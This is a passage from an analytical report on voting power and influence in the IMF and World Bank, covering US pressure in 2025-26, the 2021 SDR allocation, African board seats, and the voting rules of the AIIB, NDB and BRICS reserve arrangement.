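| Treaties | 5.7 points higher | About 60% larger | 10.4 more |
| International organisations | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Organisations with strong powers over members | No clear effect | No clear effect | 25.8 more |

In the treaty result, countries further from the United States were more likely to receive a programme, which is the opposite of what American favouritism would predict. The evidence on conditions is more consistent, with countries closer to the United States facing fewer of them on three of the four measures. This is surprising given that Thacker studied the decision to lend because he expected politics to affect it more than the loan terms.

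Distance from the average of the five largest shareholders often explained outcomes as well as distance from the United States alone, and it predicted new programmes better when distance was measured by UN votes. Apparent American influence may therefore partly reflect what several large members wanted. These members also sometimes disagree. In 1989 the United States strongly supported Mexico's request for immediate approval of a 40 per cent increase in its IMF loan, but British and German opposition led the IMF to postpone approval.

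The paper's evidence on Security Council seats is also mixed. Countries that had been on the council the year before were no more likely to start a new programme, and their programmes were no larger, but in most models those programmes had about nine fewer weighted conditions. This is only a partial test of the earlier finding, because Dreher and colleagues looked at participation in programmes, while Copelovitch and Powers looked at new programmes and measured council membership a year earlier.

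Copelovitch and Powers's results cast doubt on the claim that America's friends routinely get more money. The results are less damaging to Stone's argument, because he expects the United States to intervene only in exceptional cases, which an average over thousands of ordinary country-years could easily hide. But Copelovitch and Powers also question Stone's assumption that America's ability to act alone gives it power within the IMF. They argue that this ability can be a weakness there, because other members may want the United States to use its own resources before the IMF lends.

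### Channels of influence

The United States exerts this influence most visibly through the choice of leaders. By convention, a European heads the IMF and an American heads the World Bank. *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (Ekeghe, 2026) dates this arrangement to 1945. The United States also has influence over the European post. Thacker notes that the managing director rarely acts against American preferences, and that the United States has refused to support a second term for one whose work disappointed it. It had no formal veto over the choice, because the Executive Board can select a managing director by simple majority.

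The IMF's second-highest post usually goes to an American, often from the Treasury. This gives the US government a familiar contact near the top of an institution that a European officially runs.

The Diriyah principles of April 2026 call for an "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent" choice of IMF managing director. G20 leaders promised much the same for the IMF and the World Bank in April 2009. Since then the IMF has chosen two managing directors, both European, and the World Bank has chosen three presidents, all American. Ekeghe describes the new principle as a possible breakthrough, because members adopted it by consensus after Saudi Arabia pushed for it. It leaves out the IMF's second-ranking post and the World Bank, so the United States gave up nothing by accepting it.

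Early contact with staff may matter more in daily business. Staff prepare each loan as a package, which the Board usually approves or rejects as a whole. Thacker argues that staff know the directors' preferences and avoid proposing loans that the Board would turn down. A large shareholder can therefore affect a loan before most directors have seen it. Other directors may hesitate to oppose the United States because they may later need its support for a country they favour.

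Location makes such contact easier. Both charters require the head office to be in the country of the largest shareholder, so both institutions are in Washington, close to the Treasury and Congress. US law also requires the American director at the IMF to clear decisions with the Treasury secretary. It is hard to say how much location adds to American influence, since neither institution has moved.

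The threat to withhold money is easier to document. Congress used it openly in 2015, when it approved the quota reform and pressed for an end to the IMF's systemic exemption. Dreher and colleagues also quote a declassified US survey of several international organisations, in which officials concluded that the United States had not lost on any major policy issue when it used its resources to exert influence. The officials had an interest in presenting their work as effective, but the document at least shows that they thought of American resources as a means of control.

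### US pressure in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration withdrew from 66 international bodies, according to an October 2026 analysis by the news outlet GZERO Media, but chose to stay in the IMF and change it. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the IMF of "mission creep" and said it spent too much on climate, gender and social issues. A year later he said, "I think we are very aligned now."

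Bessent made these demands publicly, but how far they changed the IMF is harder to establish. The table separates events from claims about what caused them.

| Subject | What happened | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and gender | The IMF merged its climate and gender units into a broader economic policy department, and the US Treasury welcomed this | That US pressure caused the merger |
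| Second post | In 2025 the IMF appointed Daniel Katz, Bessent's former chief of staff | That Katz changed the IMF's decisions |
| Chief economist | In 2026 the post went to Silvana Tenreyro | That the IMF dropped another candidate, Ricardo Reis, for criticising US tariffs |
| China | The IMF urged China to rely less on exports | That it would have been milder without US pressure |
| Argentina | In 2025 the IMF agreed to lend $20 billion | That US support determined the size or terms of the loan |

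American pressure probably contributed to the change on climate and gender. Within 18 months, the IMF did what Bessent had asked, while the administration was leaving many other organisations. GZERO Media also says member countries reportedly felt pressure to avoid discussing climate change. But the merger kept some of the climate and gender work, and other events, such as the Iran war and the oil shock that followed, may have encouraged the IMF to concentrate on economic stability.

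The appointments are weaker evidence. Katz's move from the Treasury follows the old pattern for the IMF's second-highest post, though probably few of its holders have been so close to a serving Treasury secretary. Tenreyro had also criticised tariffs, so the IMF did not exclude everyone who disagreed with the administration on trade. She reportedly seemed less confrontational than Reis, which would suggest the IMF wanted to avoid a quarrel.

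On China, GZERO Media says the IMF confirmed it was responding to American calls to rebalance the world economy. That is closer to an admission of American influence than anything in the other cases. But the IMF also had an obvious economic reason to raise the subject, because China's annual trade surplus had passed $1 trillion.

American influence had limits too, even though the United States is the IMF's largest shareholder. Fitzgerald reported that in April 2026 Bessent was already praising the IMF's new direction but still asking it to drop its climate policies and complaining that its forecast for the world economy was too gloomy.

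Throughout this period the IMF was waiting for the United States to consent to the 50 per cent quota increase, so its management had good reason to avoid a dispute even without an open threat to the IMF's money. There is no public evidence that Bessent made American consent depend on changes to climate or gender work.

These events fit only part of Stone's theory. He expects the leading state to seek exceptions for particular countries while formal rules govern ordinary policy, but here the United States wanted to change ordinary policy. His account of outside options fits better. Because the United States had left so many other bodies, it was more credible that it might leave the IMF too, which gave others a stronger reason to accommodate it.

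#### The Argentina loan

The Argentina loan is much closer to the cases Stone had in mind. In spring 2025 Argentina's central bank was running short of dollars, and President Javier Milei was one of Trump's closest foreign allies. According to GZERO Media, the IMF agreed to lend the $20 billion at American urging. The United States provided another $20 billion before Argentina's midterm elections later that year, which Milei's party won.

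The case clearly meets two of Stone's conditions, since Argentina mattered to the administration and urgently needed money. The third is that the IMF made an exception to its rules, but American support for the loan does not show that it did. Argentina's shortage of dollars was a normal reason for the IMF to lend, and the loan came with conditions on economic reform. Stronger evidence would be that the IMF lent more than its staff first recommended, or waived conditions it would have enforced elsewhere.

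The second $20 billion also supports part of Stone's argument about outside options. The United States could help an ally directly, at least in this case, so it could have threatened to act without the IMF. However, it shared the risk with the other members by supporting a loan through the IMF.

#### Whether the IMF returned to its mandate

Bessent defends the US actions as bringing both institutions back to their core mandates. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the IMF. Its main purpose is monetary stability, its staff have limited time, and other organisations work on climate and gender. On this view, the IMF had taken on tasks that its founders never gave it, and the United States, as its largest shareholder, was right to object.

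Members that still want the IMF to work on climate and gender can reasonably reply that climate risk can be part of its ordinary business, because a drought or flood can damage a poor country's exports and public finances enough to force it to borrow from the IMF. Ekeghe lists climate vulnerability and food insecurity among the problems the IMF increasingly deals with in developing economies. The case for gender work is similar where women's employment affects growth, though it is less direct.

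The American position was also selective, since the administration was willing to give an institution new priorities when they suited the United States. In April 2026 Bessent asked the World Bank to give up its focus on climate and to finance critical minerals, which the administration wanted in order to reduce American dependence on China. He argued that the financing would also help developing countries earn more from their minerals, which may be true.

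A narrower programme could be better for the IMF even if it resulted from American pressure, but who made the decision also matters to junior members. The other members had more than enough votes to keep the climate and gender work as it was. However, they would have had to oppose the United States openly while waiting for it to consent to the quota increase.

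## What junior members obtain from membership

Every member of the United Nations except Cuba, Monaco and North Korea has joined the IMF, as Luongo (2025) notes in the working paper *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*. They have joined despite American dominance, mainly because the IMF offers money in a crisis. The IMF (2021) reports that by August 2021 it had provided $117 billion in new financing to 85 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, and debt relief to 29 low-income countries.

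These totals overstate what membership was worth, since some borrowers could have raised money elsewhere. But a government that private lenders no longer trust has few alternatives, so the right to ask the IMF for a loan can matter far more to it than its vote.

### What members can count on

The rules guarantee some benefits of IMF membership, while others depend on decisions by staff, management and the board.

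| Benefit | Fixed by rule | Left to discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | The right to apply; normal borrowing limits set as a multiple of quota | Approval, timing, conditions and any loan above the limits |
| New Special Drawing Rights | A portion equal to the member's quota share | Whether, when and how many to create |
| Information | A regular review of the member's economy; board papers, through its director | Training and technical help |
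| Representation | A vote in electing a director | Who gets the post and whom the director consults |

A member that wants a loan first tells the IMF. Staff then write a brief, negotiate terms in the country and prepare a report, while the government drafts a letter formally requesting the loan. The Executive Board then votes and almost always approves. The member has a right to start this process but isn't guaranteed any particular result.

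The Board can also approve loans above the quota limits. Argentina's quota is worth roughly $4.1 billion, and its 2025 loan of $20 billion was nearly five times that, on top of large earlier loans.

The IMF's financial exposure, as well as political favour, affects how the Board sees a loan. In *Guardians of the Balance Sheet*, Angin and Breen measured the tone of directors' remarks in four decades of transcripts. They found that tone depended more on how much money the IMF would have at risk than on the borrower's politics or economy. Directors spoke noticeably less warmly about large loans when the IMF was short of funds. Tone is only a rough guide to the terms a borrower gets, but the result suggests that much of the Board's caution comes from the concern any lender has about its money.

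Borrowers also pay for much of what the IMF does. According to IMF figures cited in *Uneven Patterns of Governance* (Woods and Lombardi 2006), borrowers' share of the IMF's running costs and additions to its reserves rose from 28 per cent in 1980 to 71 per cent in 2000. Rich members supply most of the money the IMF lends, but they pay little towards services they also use, such as assessments of financial systems. Middle-income borrowers bear most of this cost, because the poorest countries borrow on cheaper terms from separate trust funds.

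### The 2021 allocation of Special Drawing Rights

The clearest benefit fixed by rule is a share of any new SDRs. A government cannot spend SDRs directly, but it can exchange them with other members for dollars, euros or another hard currency. The IMF sets their value daily based on five currencies, according to Bretton Woods Project's *What are Special Drawing Rights (SDRs)?* (2021). SDRs come without conditions and do not add to a country's debt, according to *Special Drawing Rights* by CEPR, an American think tank that favours larger allocations. However, a member that holds fewer SDRs than it has received pays interest on the difference.

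A general allocation of special drawing rights (SDRs) needs 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, which holds more than 15 per cent, can veto it. When the IMF's planning period for 2017–21 began, the managing director proposed no allocation. In March 2021, a year into the pandemic, Kristalina Georgieva, by then the managing director, began consulting members about one. The governors approved it on 2 August, and three weeks later every member received SDRs worth 95.85 per cent of its quota.

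The table converts the amounts in the IMF's *2021 General SDR Allocation* at the exchange rate on the day of approval. Malawi's amount is calculated from its quota of SDR 138.8 million. The voting shares are for April 2025, except the low-income group's, which is the IMF's 2010 projection.

| Recipient | SDRs received | Value | Share of allocation | Voting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 79.5 billion | $113.6 billion | 17.43% | 16.49% |
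| All low-income countries | about 15 billion | about $21 billion | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Malawi | 133 million | $190 million | 0.029% | 0.056% |
| Tuvalu | 2.4 million | $3.4 million | 0.0005% | 0.029% |

The United States received more than five times as many SDRs as all low-income countries combined, though it did not need extra reserves. It received about 600 times as many as Malawi but has about 290 times as many votes. The first gap is wider because basic votes, which make up nearly all of Tuvalu's voting share, bring no SDRs. If the IMF had distributed the allocation by voting share instead, Malawi would have received about $367 million.

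The allocation was still valuable to poor countries. It was worth as much as 6 per cent of annual output in some, and Malawi's was almost as large as its quota. Malawi, Ethiopia and Jordan were among the countries that exchanged all or nearly all of their SDRs for hard currency, according to CEPR's *September data shows countries continue to use Special Drawing Rights*. Sri Lanka, which was running out of foreign exchange, used 85 per cent of its $790 million (CEPR 2021). None of these governments had to negotiate with the IMF or win over a large shareholder to receive its SDRs.

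Junior members had little control over when the IMF would allocate special drawing rights or how large the allocation would be. US law lets the Treasury support an allocation up to the size of the US quota without new legislation, and an allocation of 95.85 per cent of quotas falls just under that limit. In 2022 a bill in Congress proposed a much larger allocation. CEPR calculated that the bill would give Ukraine more than three times the $2.75 billion it could expect from an allocation that the Treasury could support without new legislation.

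Richer members could choose to pass on SDRs they did not need. By January 2022 they had pledged $45 billion, including $10 billion from China, according to *Special drawing rights (re)allocation* (Bilal, 2022). Bilal's table lists no pledge from the United States. Much of this money was to reach poorer countries as loans.

Even after members agreed to a correction, they could wait years to receive it. Countries that joined the IMF after 1981, about a fifth of the membership by 1997, had never received an allocation of Special Drawing Rights (SDRs). Governors approved a special allocation in 1997 to make up for this, but it required a charter amendment and therefore US acceptance. The amendment took effect in August 2009, according to the IMF's *Special Drawing Rights*, and members received SDR 21.5 billion the following month.

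### What a seat on the board is worth

If informal influence matters as much as Stone argues, a country should gain from having one of its officials in the boardroom. In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, Kaja and Werker (2010) tested this by comparing World Bank funding for developing countries on the Executive Board with funding for those off it. They counted a country as on the board while one of its nationals was an executive director.

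Countries on the board could expect more than twice as much IBRD funding as countries off it, an average difference of $60 million. The difference grew in years when many countries wanted IBRD loans, particularly for countries in the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker attribute the gain to informal rules and norms in the boardroom rather than to votes. This is plausible because a director with 3 per cent of the votes cannot approve a loan alone.

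Board membership showed no significant effect on how much a country received from IDA, probably because IDA divides most of its money by a formula that relies on staff ratings of each country's policies. Before 1989, when the ratings counted for less, countries on the board received more from IDA. Such a formula protects the many junior members without a board seat by removing the advantage of the few that have one.

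*Does being an IMF executive board member (Re)pay?* (Malan, 2018) also links a seat on the IMF's board to larger loans, using data on 99 countries from 1984 to 2014. But countries do not get seats at random, so this link may overstate the value of a seat. Governments that are skilled at dealing with the institution may win both seats and loans, and a government that expects a crisis may try harder to get a seat.

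Luongo reduces this problem by studying only the two African constituencies that existed at the IMF until 2024. Their members take turns in an order set well in advance, so a country's turn should have little to do with its need for money. The data cover 1980 to 2019 and include 10,966 loan conditions in 337 programmes. In simplified form, the model is:

conditions = β × board seat + economic factors + country effect + year effect

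β is the difference a seat makes to the number of conditions a country faces in a year, after controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them. A country counts as having a seat if it supplies the director or the alternate, the deputy who can vote when the director is absent.

Countries with a seat had about four more conditions a year. Luongo argues that the extra conditions benefit the government, because leaders can blame the IMF for reforms they want but fear to propose. The increase was largest for labour conditions, which can weaken unions, and for conditions meant to make growth greener or more inclusive, which can make a programme more popular. Conditions that the United States tends to favour, such as spending cuts and freer trade, did not clearly increase, which counts against the idea that large members were simply putting pressure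 on whoever held the seat.

The interpretation is uncertain. Luongo counts years without a programme as having zero conditions, so some of the increase could arise because countries with a seat borrow more often. However, a second test that left those years out gave broadly similar results. Workers may also not regard the seat as a benefit if their government uses it to weaken unions with the IMF's help.

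More direct evidence indicates that directors use the post to help their own countries. An executive director took part in 10 of 19 loan negotiations with African countries that had a seat, compared with 34 of 196 with those that did not. African directors also spoke for nearly twice as long when the Board was discussing their own country. Edwin Mtei, a Tanzanian who served on the Board, wrote in his memoir that he could give his full attention to the rest of his constituency only after Tanzania's programme was settled.

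### How constituencies treat their smaller members

Most junior members rarely or never hold a seat, so their influence depends on how their constituency works. Woods and Lombardi describe three patterns at the IMF in 2004.

| Pattern | Who served as director | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant country | Always the same country | Groups led by Canada, Italy, India, Brazil, the Netherlands and Switzerland |
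| An inner circle | Several larger members in turn | Spain, Mexico and Venezuela; the five Nordic countries |
| Broadly equal | All members in turn | The two African groups |

The patterns mostly followed the distribution of votes, which Woods and Lombardi measure with a Gini coefficient. A score of 0 means that all members have equal votes, and a score close to 1 means that one member has almost all of them. Canada's group scored 0.90 and the larger African group 0.41. But Iran always supplied the director for the group with the most equal votes, and one Iranian had held the post for about 14 years.

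Under equal rotation, each country holds a seat very rarely. Directors from the 24-member African group usually served four years, so a full rotation would have taken 96 years. In the 19-member group, with two-year terms, it would have taken 38 years. If a seat brings larger or better loans, most African governments could expect that benefit about once in a generation at best.

Members have little control over a director from another country. They elect the director for a two-year term and cannot dismiss him or her before it ends. The director's votes are valid even if they go against the members' instructions. By contrast, the United States can replace its own director at will. Woods and Lombardi conclude that countries in shared constituencies hand over much more authority to the IMF than countries with their own director.

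Good procedures can partly make up for a junior member's small share of the votes. In the Nordic-Baltic group, the country holding the director's post sent draft positions on important matters to the other capitals for comment, and the group published reports on the positions it had taken. Estonia had about 1 per cent of the group's votes, so its partners did not need its agreement, but it could comment before the director spoke. This arrangement depended on about 40 officials across the eight countries, a level of staffing that most developing countries could not match.

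Small members that join a group led by a rich country gain access to a larger block of votes, but the director who casts them may have different interests. Several people told Woods and Lombardi that the Belgian and Spanish directors tended to advance their borrowing members' views, while the Dutch and Swiss directors sided more often with lenders. They suggest this is because Belgium and Spain faced stronger partners, such as Turkey and Mexico. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on four groups and on impressions from interviews. Spain's group was also only slightly more equal than the Dutch one.

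Some small members receive other benefits instead of influence. Switzerland and Canada have given aid to countries in their constituencies, and Italy has provided technical assistance. According to Luongo, the Central Asian members of the Swiss group give up their chance to hold the group's seat in return for aid. This may be a sensible trade for a government with almost no votes.

### The added African seats

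Sub-Saharan African countries had two directors on each board in 2005, when *A note on decision-making reform in the IMF* (Woods, 2005) described plans to strengthen the directors' offices. The most obvious problem was workload. If the 21 poorest countries in the IMF's 24-member African group all had programmes with two reviews a year, the director's office would have to follow about 42 staff visits, as well as debt relief cases and general policy. In 2003 the Board gave African directors more advisers, but each director still covered about 20 countries.

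The World Bank added a third seat for African governments before the IMF did, as part of its 2010 reform. African governments had wanted the seat enough to moderate their other demands, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Who should control the bank* (2008). Other developing countries insisted on parity, an equal division of votes between developed and developing members, but African governments worried that they would lose the seat if they pressed for parity. Parity needed the agreement of the countries that would lose votes, so African governments probably gave up little by being cautious.

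The IMF followed 14 years later. Ministers called for the seat at the October 2023 annual meetings in Marrakech, governors approved it in July 2024, and the enlarged board took office on 1 November, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, and BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper. The decision needed 85 per cent of the votes, the same majority as a change to quotas, but the process took little more than a year. No member lost votes or had to contribute more money, and the US Congress did not have to approve the change.

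The extra seat should make representation more practical. With three directors for 45 countries, each director represents 15 on average, so a country would wait about 30 years for its turn with two-year terms, or 60 with four-year terms. It is still unclear whether African members have obtained better loans or policies as a result. The IMF seat is too recent to judge, and Luongo's data end before it existed. The World Bank seat came with a realignment of votes and a capital increase, so its separate effect would be hard to measure.

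### When junior members have changed a decision

There are few clear cases of junior members changing or stopping a policy against the wishes of the largest shareholders. The best example is still Madrid in 1994, when developing countries blocked a limited SDR issue but did not get the larger one they wanted.

Developing countries had more success as negotiators in 2003. The IMF's board could not agree on rules about transparency, and the deadlock ended only when the G7 (seven large advanced economies) negotiated with the G11 (the directors of eleven developing-country constituencies). The G7 directors had 47 per cent of the votes and needed only one or two more directors for a majority. They negotiated with the G11 anyway, which suggests that the preference for consensus gave developing countries a stronger position than their votes did. It is less clear how far the final agreement reflected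 what developing countries wanted.

Objections alone have usually not been enough to change a decision. According to press reports cited by Luongo, about half of the IMF's directors had concerns about the 2025 loan to Argentina because they thought the Trump administration's friendship with President Milei had influenced it. The Board still approved the loan. The five largest shareholders' remarks seem to have more influence. *Formal governance matters* (2025) examined 3,111 board discussions of developing countries and found that when these five members called for freer markets, the country's later loans tended to contain more free-market conditions.

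The poorest countries have a larger share of votes at IDA than at the IBRD, but they gain less from it than one would expect. Donors negotiate each round of funding through representatives called deputies, a role that IDA's charter does not provide for. The deputies' report goes to the Executive Board and then to the governors for a vote. Mohammed (2008) quotes an acknowledgement that the Board had never changed one of these reports. By the time borrowing countries could use their votes, the donors had already settled the terms of their contributions.

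The public record probably omits some successes. Staff try to settle directors' objections before a loan reaches the Board, so a junior member may obtain a change that never appears in a vote. Luongo's evidence suggests that this happens mainly with a country's own loan, which matters a great deal to its government and usually much less to the United States.

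## The turn to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank

Governments that wanted more votes than the IMF and the World Bank would give them could also found their own institutions. In July 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa signed the charter of the New Development Bank (NDB). A year later, China and a much larger group of countries signed the charter of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The United States is not a member of either bank. Both lend mainly for infrastructure, such as railways, power plants and water systems.

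The AIIB's rules in the table come from the charter text published by the UK Government, and the NDB's come from the United Nations' *Agreement on the New Development Bank* (2014).

| | AIIB | NDB |
|---|---|---|
| Charter signed | 29 June 2015 | 15 July 2014 |
| Start | Launched in January 2016 | Charter in force on 3 July 2015 |
| Founders | 57 | 5 |
| Members | 111 approved by January 2026 | 10 by June 2026 |
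| Authorised capital | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Votes | One per share, an equal part of the basic votes, and 600 for each founder | One per share |
| Largest voting share | China, 26.4% | Each founder, 18.76% at the end of 2025 |
| Hardest decisions | Three-quarters of votes and two-thirds of governors | Two-thirds of votes and four of the five founders |
| Head office | Beijing | Shanghai |

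### China's veto at the AIIB

Basic votes make up 12 per cent of all votes at the AIIB. The total number of votes is therefore:

Total = (all shares + 600 × number of founders) ÷ 0.88

China agreed to provide $29.78 billion, or 30.34 per cent, of the capital, IBTimes UK reported when members signed the charter. At $100,000 a share, this is about 297,800 of 981,500 shares. With 57 founders, the formula gives a total of about 1,154,200 votes, including 2,430 basic votes for each member. China's three kinds of votes add up to about 300,830, or 26.06 per cent of the total.

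The AIIB's charter requires a Super Majority, including three-quarters of all votes, for the most important decisions. The other founders together had 73.94 per cent, so China could block these decisions alone. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, noted at the time that China had only narrowly cleared the 25 per cent it needed.

China can keep its veto for as long as it wants, although its margin looks thin. The charter authorises one million shares, and later members have taken theirs from what the founders left. If other countries took every remaining share and 111 members divided the basic votes, China would still have 25.5 per cent of the vote. Creating more shares would need a Super Majority, which China can block, and every member has a right to buy its portion of an increase.

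This veto covers more than the American one at the IMF and the World Bank, which does not formally extend to the choice of a World Bank president or to IMF lending policy. The AIIB's governors need a Super Majority to elect or remove the president, change the size of the board or increase the bank's capital. Its directors need three-quarters of the votes to decide major operational and financial policies, but only a majority of the votes cast to approve ordinary loans.

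Small members also have stronger formal rights at the AIIB than at the World Bank. Basic votes make up more than twice as large a share of the total, and a Super Majority requires the support of two-thirds of the governors as well as a set share of the votes. With 111 members, any 38 could block such a decision, however little capital they had provided. In the 2025 review, the World Bank's directors rejected requiring a majority of members, as well as of votes, to choose its president.

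Founders have a lasting advantage over countries that joined later. Again assuming full subscription and 111 members, a founder with 100 shares, worth $10 million, would have 0.17 per cent of the votes, compared with 0.12 per cent for a later member with the same shares. Governments therefore had a reason to join early, before they could see how China would use its position.

Directors at the AIIB and the NDB can cast different members' votes separately, whereas an IMF director must cast a constituency's votes as a block. A small member of either new bank can therefore at least have its own vote counted when it disagrees with the others in its constituency.

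The AIIB's directors are non-resident and do not work at the bank full time, and the bank has delegated the approval of some projects to its president. These arrangements save money and time, but they give directors fewer chances to influence a loan before a decision. At the World Bank and the IMF, a seat on the board seems to have given members more influence than the votes attached to it.

### Equal founders at the New Development Bank

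The NDB's five founders each subscribed $10 billion, $2 billion as paid-in capital and the rest as a guarantee. India pressed for equal shares so that no member could dominate, India TV reported from the summit in Fortaleza, Brazil, where the five signed the charter. India had also wanted the head office in New Delhi, but it accepted Shanghai and received the first presidency instead.

No founder of the New Development Bank has a veto. Even decisions that need a special majority require the support of only four of the five founders and two-thirds of the votes, so any two founders can block them. The presidency rotates among the founders, and each of the other four supplies at least one vice-president. China therefore accepted a much weaker formal position than it obtained at the AIIB.

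Equality among the founders did not extend to later members. The charter rules out any new subscription that would:

- reduce the founders' combined votes below 55 per cent;
- raise the combined votes of members that do not borrow above 20 per cent;
- raise the votes of any single non-founder above 7 per cent.

At the end of 2025 the four later members together held 6.2 per cent of the votes, based on the capital figures in the New Development Bank's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If non-founders subscribed as much as the first limit allows, about $41 billion, they could reach 45 per cent. At least five of them would be needed to block a two-thirds majority, and they could never pass anything without founders. The bank has no basic votes to help the smallest members.

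Each of the five founders also appoints a director to a board limited to ten, so later members compete for at most five seats. Uzbekistan became the tenth member in June 2026, according to the New Development Bank (2026), while Colombia, Ethiopia and Uruguay had gained approval by the end of 2025 but had yet to complete accession.

The New Development Bank is probably smaller because its five founders chose equal votes. South Africa, the founder with the smallest economy, had to match the contribution of China, whose economy was more than 20 times as large, so South Africa's budget limited what all five put in. The AIIB could take almost $30 billion from China because its other members accepted a larger Chinese vote.

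### The BRICS reserve arrangement

In Fortaleza the five governments also signed a treaty on the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, under which they promise to lend to one another in a financial crisis. It came into force on 30 July 2015 with commitments of $100 billion, according to *The Contingent Reserve Arrangement Treaty comes into force*, a notice from the Russian business association RSPP. The money stays in each country's reserves until another member needs it.

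A member can borrow up to its commitment times a multiplier of 0.5 for China, 2 for South Africa and 1 for the others. Under the treaty text published by BRICS, a member needs only the lending members' agreement to borrow 30 per cent of this limit. For the other 70 per cent, it must also show that it has an IMF programme and is keeping to the terms.

| Member | Commitment | Maximum loan | Available without the IMF | Available only with an IMF programme |
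|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $41bn | $20.5bn | $6.2bn | $14.4bn |
| Brazil, India and Russia, each | $18bn | $18bn | $5.4bn | $12.6bn |
| South Africa | $5bn | $10bn | $3bn | $7bn |

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, presented the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement as a substitute for the IMF. Steil and Walker replied, in *Is the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement a Substitute for the IMF?*, that the amounts available without an IMF programme were tiny compared with what Russia and Brazil had borrowed from the IMF in earlier crises. A government in serious trouble would still have to negotiate with the IMF, where the United States has more influence than any other member.

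The link to the IMF probably suited the lenders. A country that lends to another in a crisis wants to know that the borrower will change the policies that caused it, but none of the five seemed to want to impose conditions on the others. The IMF already had the staff to impose them and could take the blame for them. The five governments were therefore willing to criticise the IMF's voting shares while relying on its judgement to protect their money.

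### Whether the delayed IMF reform caused the new banks

The claim that Congress drove large developing countries to build their own banks assumes that these countries were dissatisfied with their votes and that they would have acted differently if Congress had approved the 2010 reform on time. Their dissatisfaction is well documented, but the dates only partly support the second assumption.

| Date | IMF reform | New institutions |
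|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Governors approve it | |
| March 2012 | | BRICS leaders take up the idea of a bank in New Delhi |
| October 2012 | Members miss the target date | |
| 2013 | The US administration formally asks Congress for approval | BRICS leaders announce the bank in March; China proposes the AIIB in October |
| January 2014 | Congress declines to approve it | |
| July 2014 | | Five governments sign the NDB charter and the reserve treaty |
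| June 2015 | | Members sign the AIIB charter |
| December 2015 | Congress approves it | |
| January 2016 | It enters into force | The AIIB is launched |

The NDB's charter traces the decision to create the bank to the New Delhi summit, seven months before the IMF reform was due. Many other members were also late then, so Congress alone could not have been the reason for the decision. The delay could have influenced the later stages, since the five governments signed the charter six months after Congress first refused to approve the reform. It could also have influenced the AIIB, which China proposed a year after the reform was due.

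Some founders themselves linked the new banks to the lack of voting reform. At Fortaleza, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, said that the IMF "urgently needs to review its distribution of voting power", as Dawn reported. *BRICS Joint Financial Architecture*, a paper on the website of the BRICS think tanks council, names the failure to carry out reforms agreed in the G20 as one factor behind the NDB and the reserve arrangement. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's dissatisfaction with its voting share is widely recognised as a factor in the AIIB's creation.

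Rousseff later gave a different account. As president of the NDB, she wrote in its 2025 annual report that the founders had established it "not as a reaction to existing models". Each statement suited her position when she made it. In 2014 she was pressing for IMF reform, and by 2026 she was presenting an established bank to investors and possible members.

The charters refer to infrastructure but not to votes at other institutions. The AIIB's preamble, reprinted in Oman's decree ratifying the charter (Qanoon.om, *مرسوم سلطاني رقم ٣١ / ٢٠١٦*, 2016), describes a bank that would complement the existing ones and bring more money to Asia. The founders had reason to use such language because they wanted European members and good credit ratings, so it is weak evidence of their motives. But there are independent reasons to think that infrastructure mattered.

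#### Other motives

Developing countries had long wanted more and faster lending for infrastructure. The World Bank takes more than two years on average to move a project from concept to first payment, while the AIIB has taken about seven months from concept to approval. These figures overstate the difference because they end at different stages, but borrowers do complain about the World Bank's procedures. A new bank could have attracted borrowers even if votes in the existing banks had exactly matched members' economic output.

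China also had construction companies looking for work abroad. Chinese companies recently won about 20 per cent of the value of civil works contracts from multilateral development banks, and 40 per cent at the Asian Development Bank, according to the Congressional Research Service. More lending for Asian infrastructure was likely to bring them more business. The AIIB's charter forbids the bank to restrict purchases from any country, so it cannot reserve contracts for Chinese companies, but they do not need this protection because they already win open competitions.

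As motives, status and control are harder to separate from the complaint about votes. China was already lending heavily to the IMF without receiving votes in return. At the AIIB, which most European governments joined, it obtained the head office, the first presidency and a veto. Its money brought it both votes and leadership there, which an approved IMF reform would not have done.

The 2010 reform would also have left much of the original grievance in place. China's new share of IMF votes was out of date before it took effect, and the reform did not change votes at the World Bank, the closest existing equivalent of the new banks. The BRICS reserve arrangement is the new institution that most resembles the IMF, and its founders tied most of its money to IMF programmes.

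The delay therefore probably strengthened the case for the new banks and made other governments more willing to join, but the evidence does not show that prompt approval would have prevented the banks' creation. Showing this would require records of what Chinese and other officials expected to do if Congress acted, and their public statements are a poor substitute. Congress's eventual approval did not lead any founder to abandon the projects, but by then the founders had spent years on them.

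### Lipscy's theory of outside options

The new banks could have made reform easier even if the delay did not cause them. The political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that institutions adjust faster to changes in their members' power when those members have good outside options, meaning what they can obtain elsewhere if they bypass the institution.

His argument starts with a member whose economy has grown and that wants a larger share of control. The members that would lose votes can safely refuse unless the rising member can easily take its money and business elsewhere. If it can, the institution risks becoming less important, which gives the others a reason to compromise.

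The quality of the alternatives to an institution depends largely on what it does. A small group of countries can finance a road or a power station, and many national and regional lenders already do. Crisis lending is harder to duplicate because it needs a large pool of money, members whose crises do not all happen at once, and enough authority to make borrowers change their policies. Lipscy therefore expects more competition in development lending, and faster change at the World Bank than at the IMF.

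The IMF and the World Bank are useful to compare because their members and voting rules are so similar. Lipscy finds that shares at the World Bank have followed changes in economic weight more closely than shares at the IMF. Japan, for example, became the second-largest shareholder at the World Bank several years before it did at the IMF.

The theory also fits the new institutions. China and its partners found it much easier to build an alternative to the World Bank than to the IMF. The development banks lend independently of the World Bank, while the reserve arrangement relies on the IMF for its larger loans.

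The record of voting shares is less clear. Since the AIIB opened, the World Bank has agreed to one realignment, in 2018, and the IMF to none, as Lipscy would predict. But China's voting share is still slightly lower at the World Bank than at the IMF, where members are supposed to have worse alternatives.

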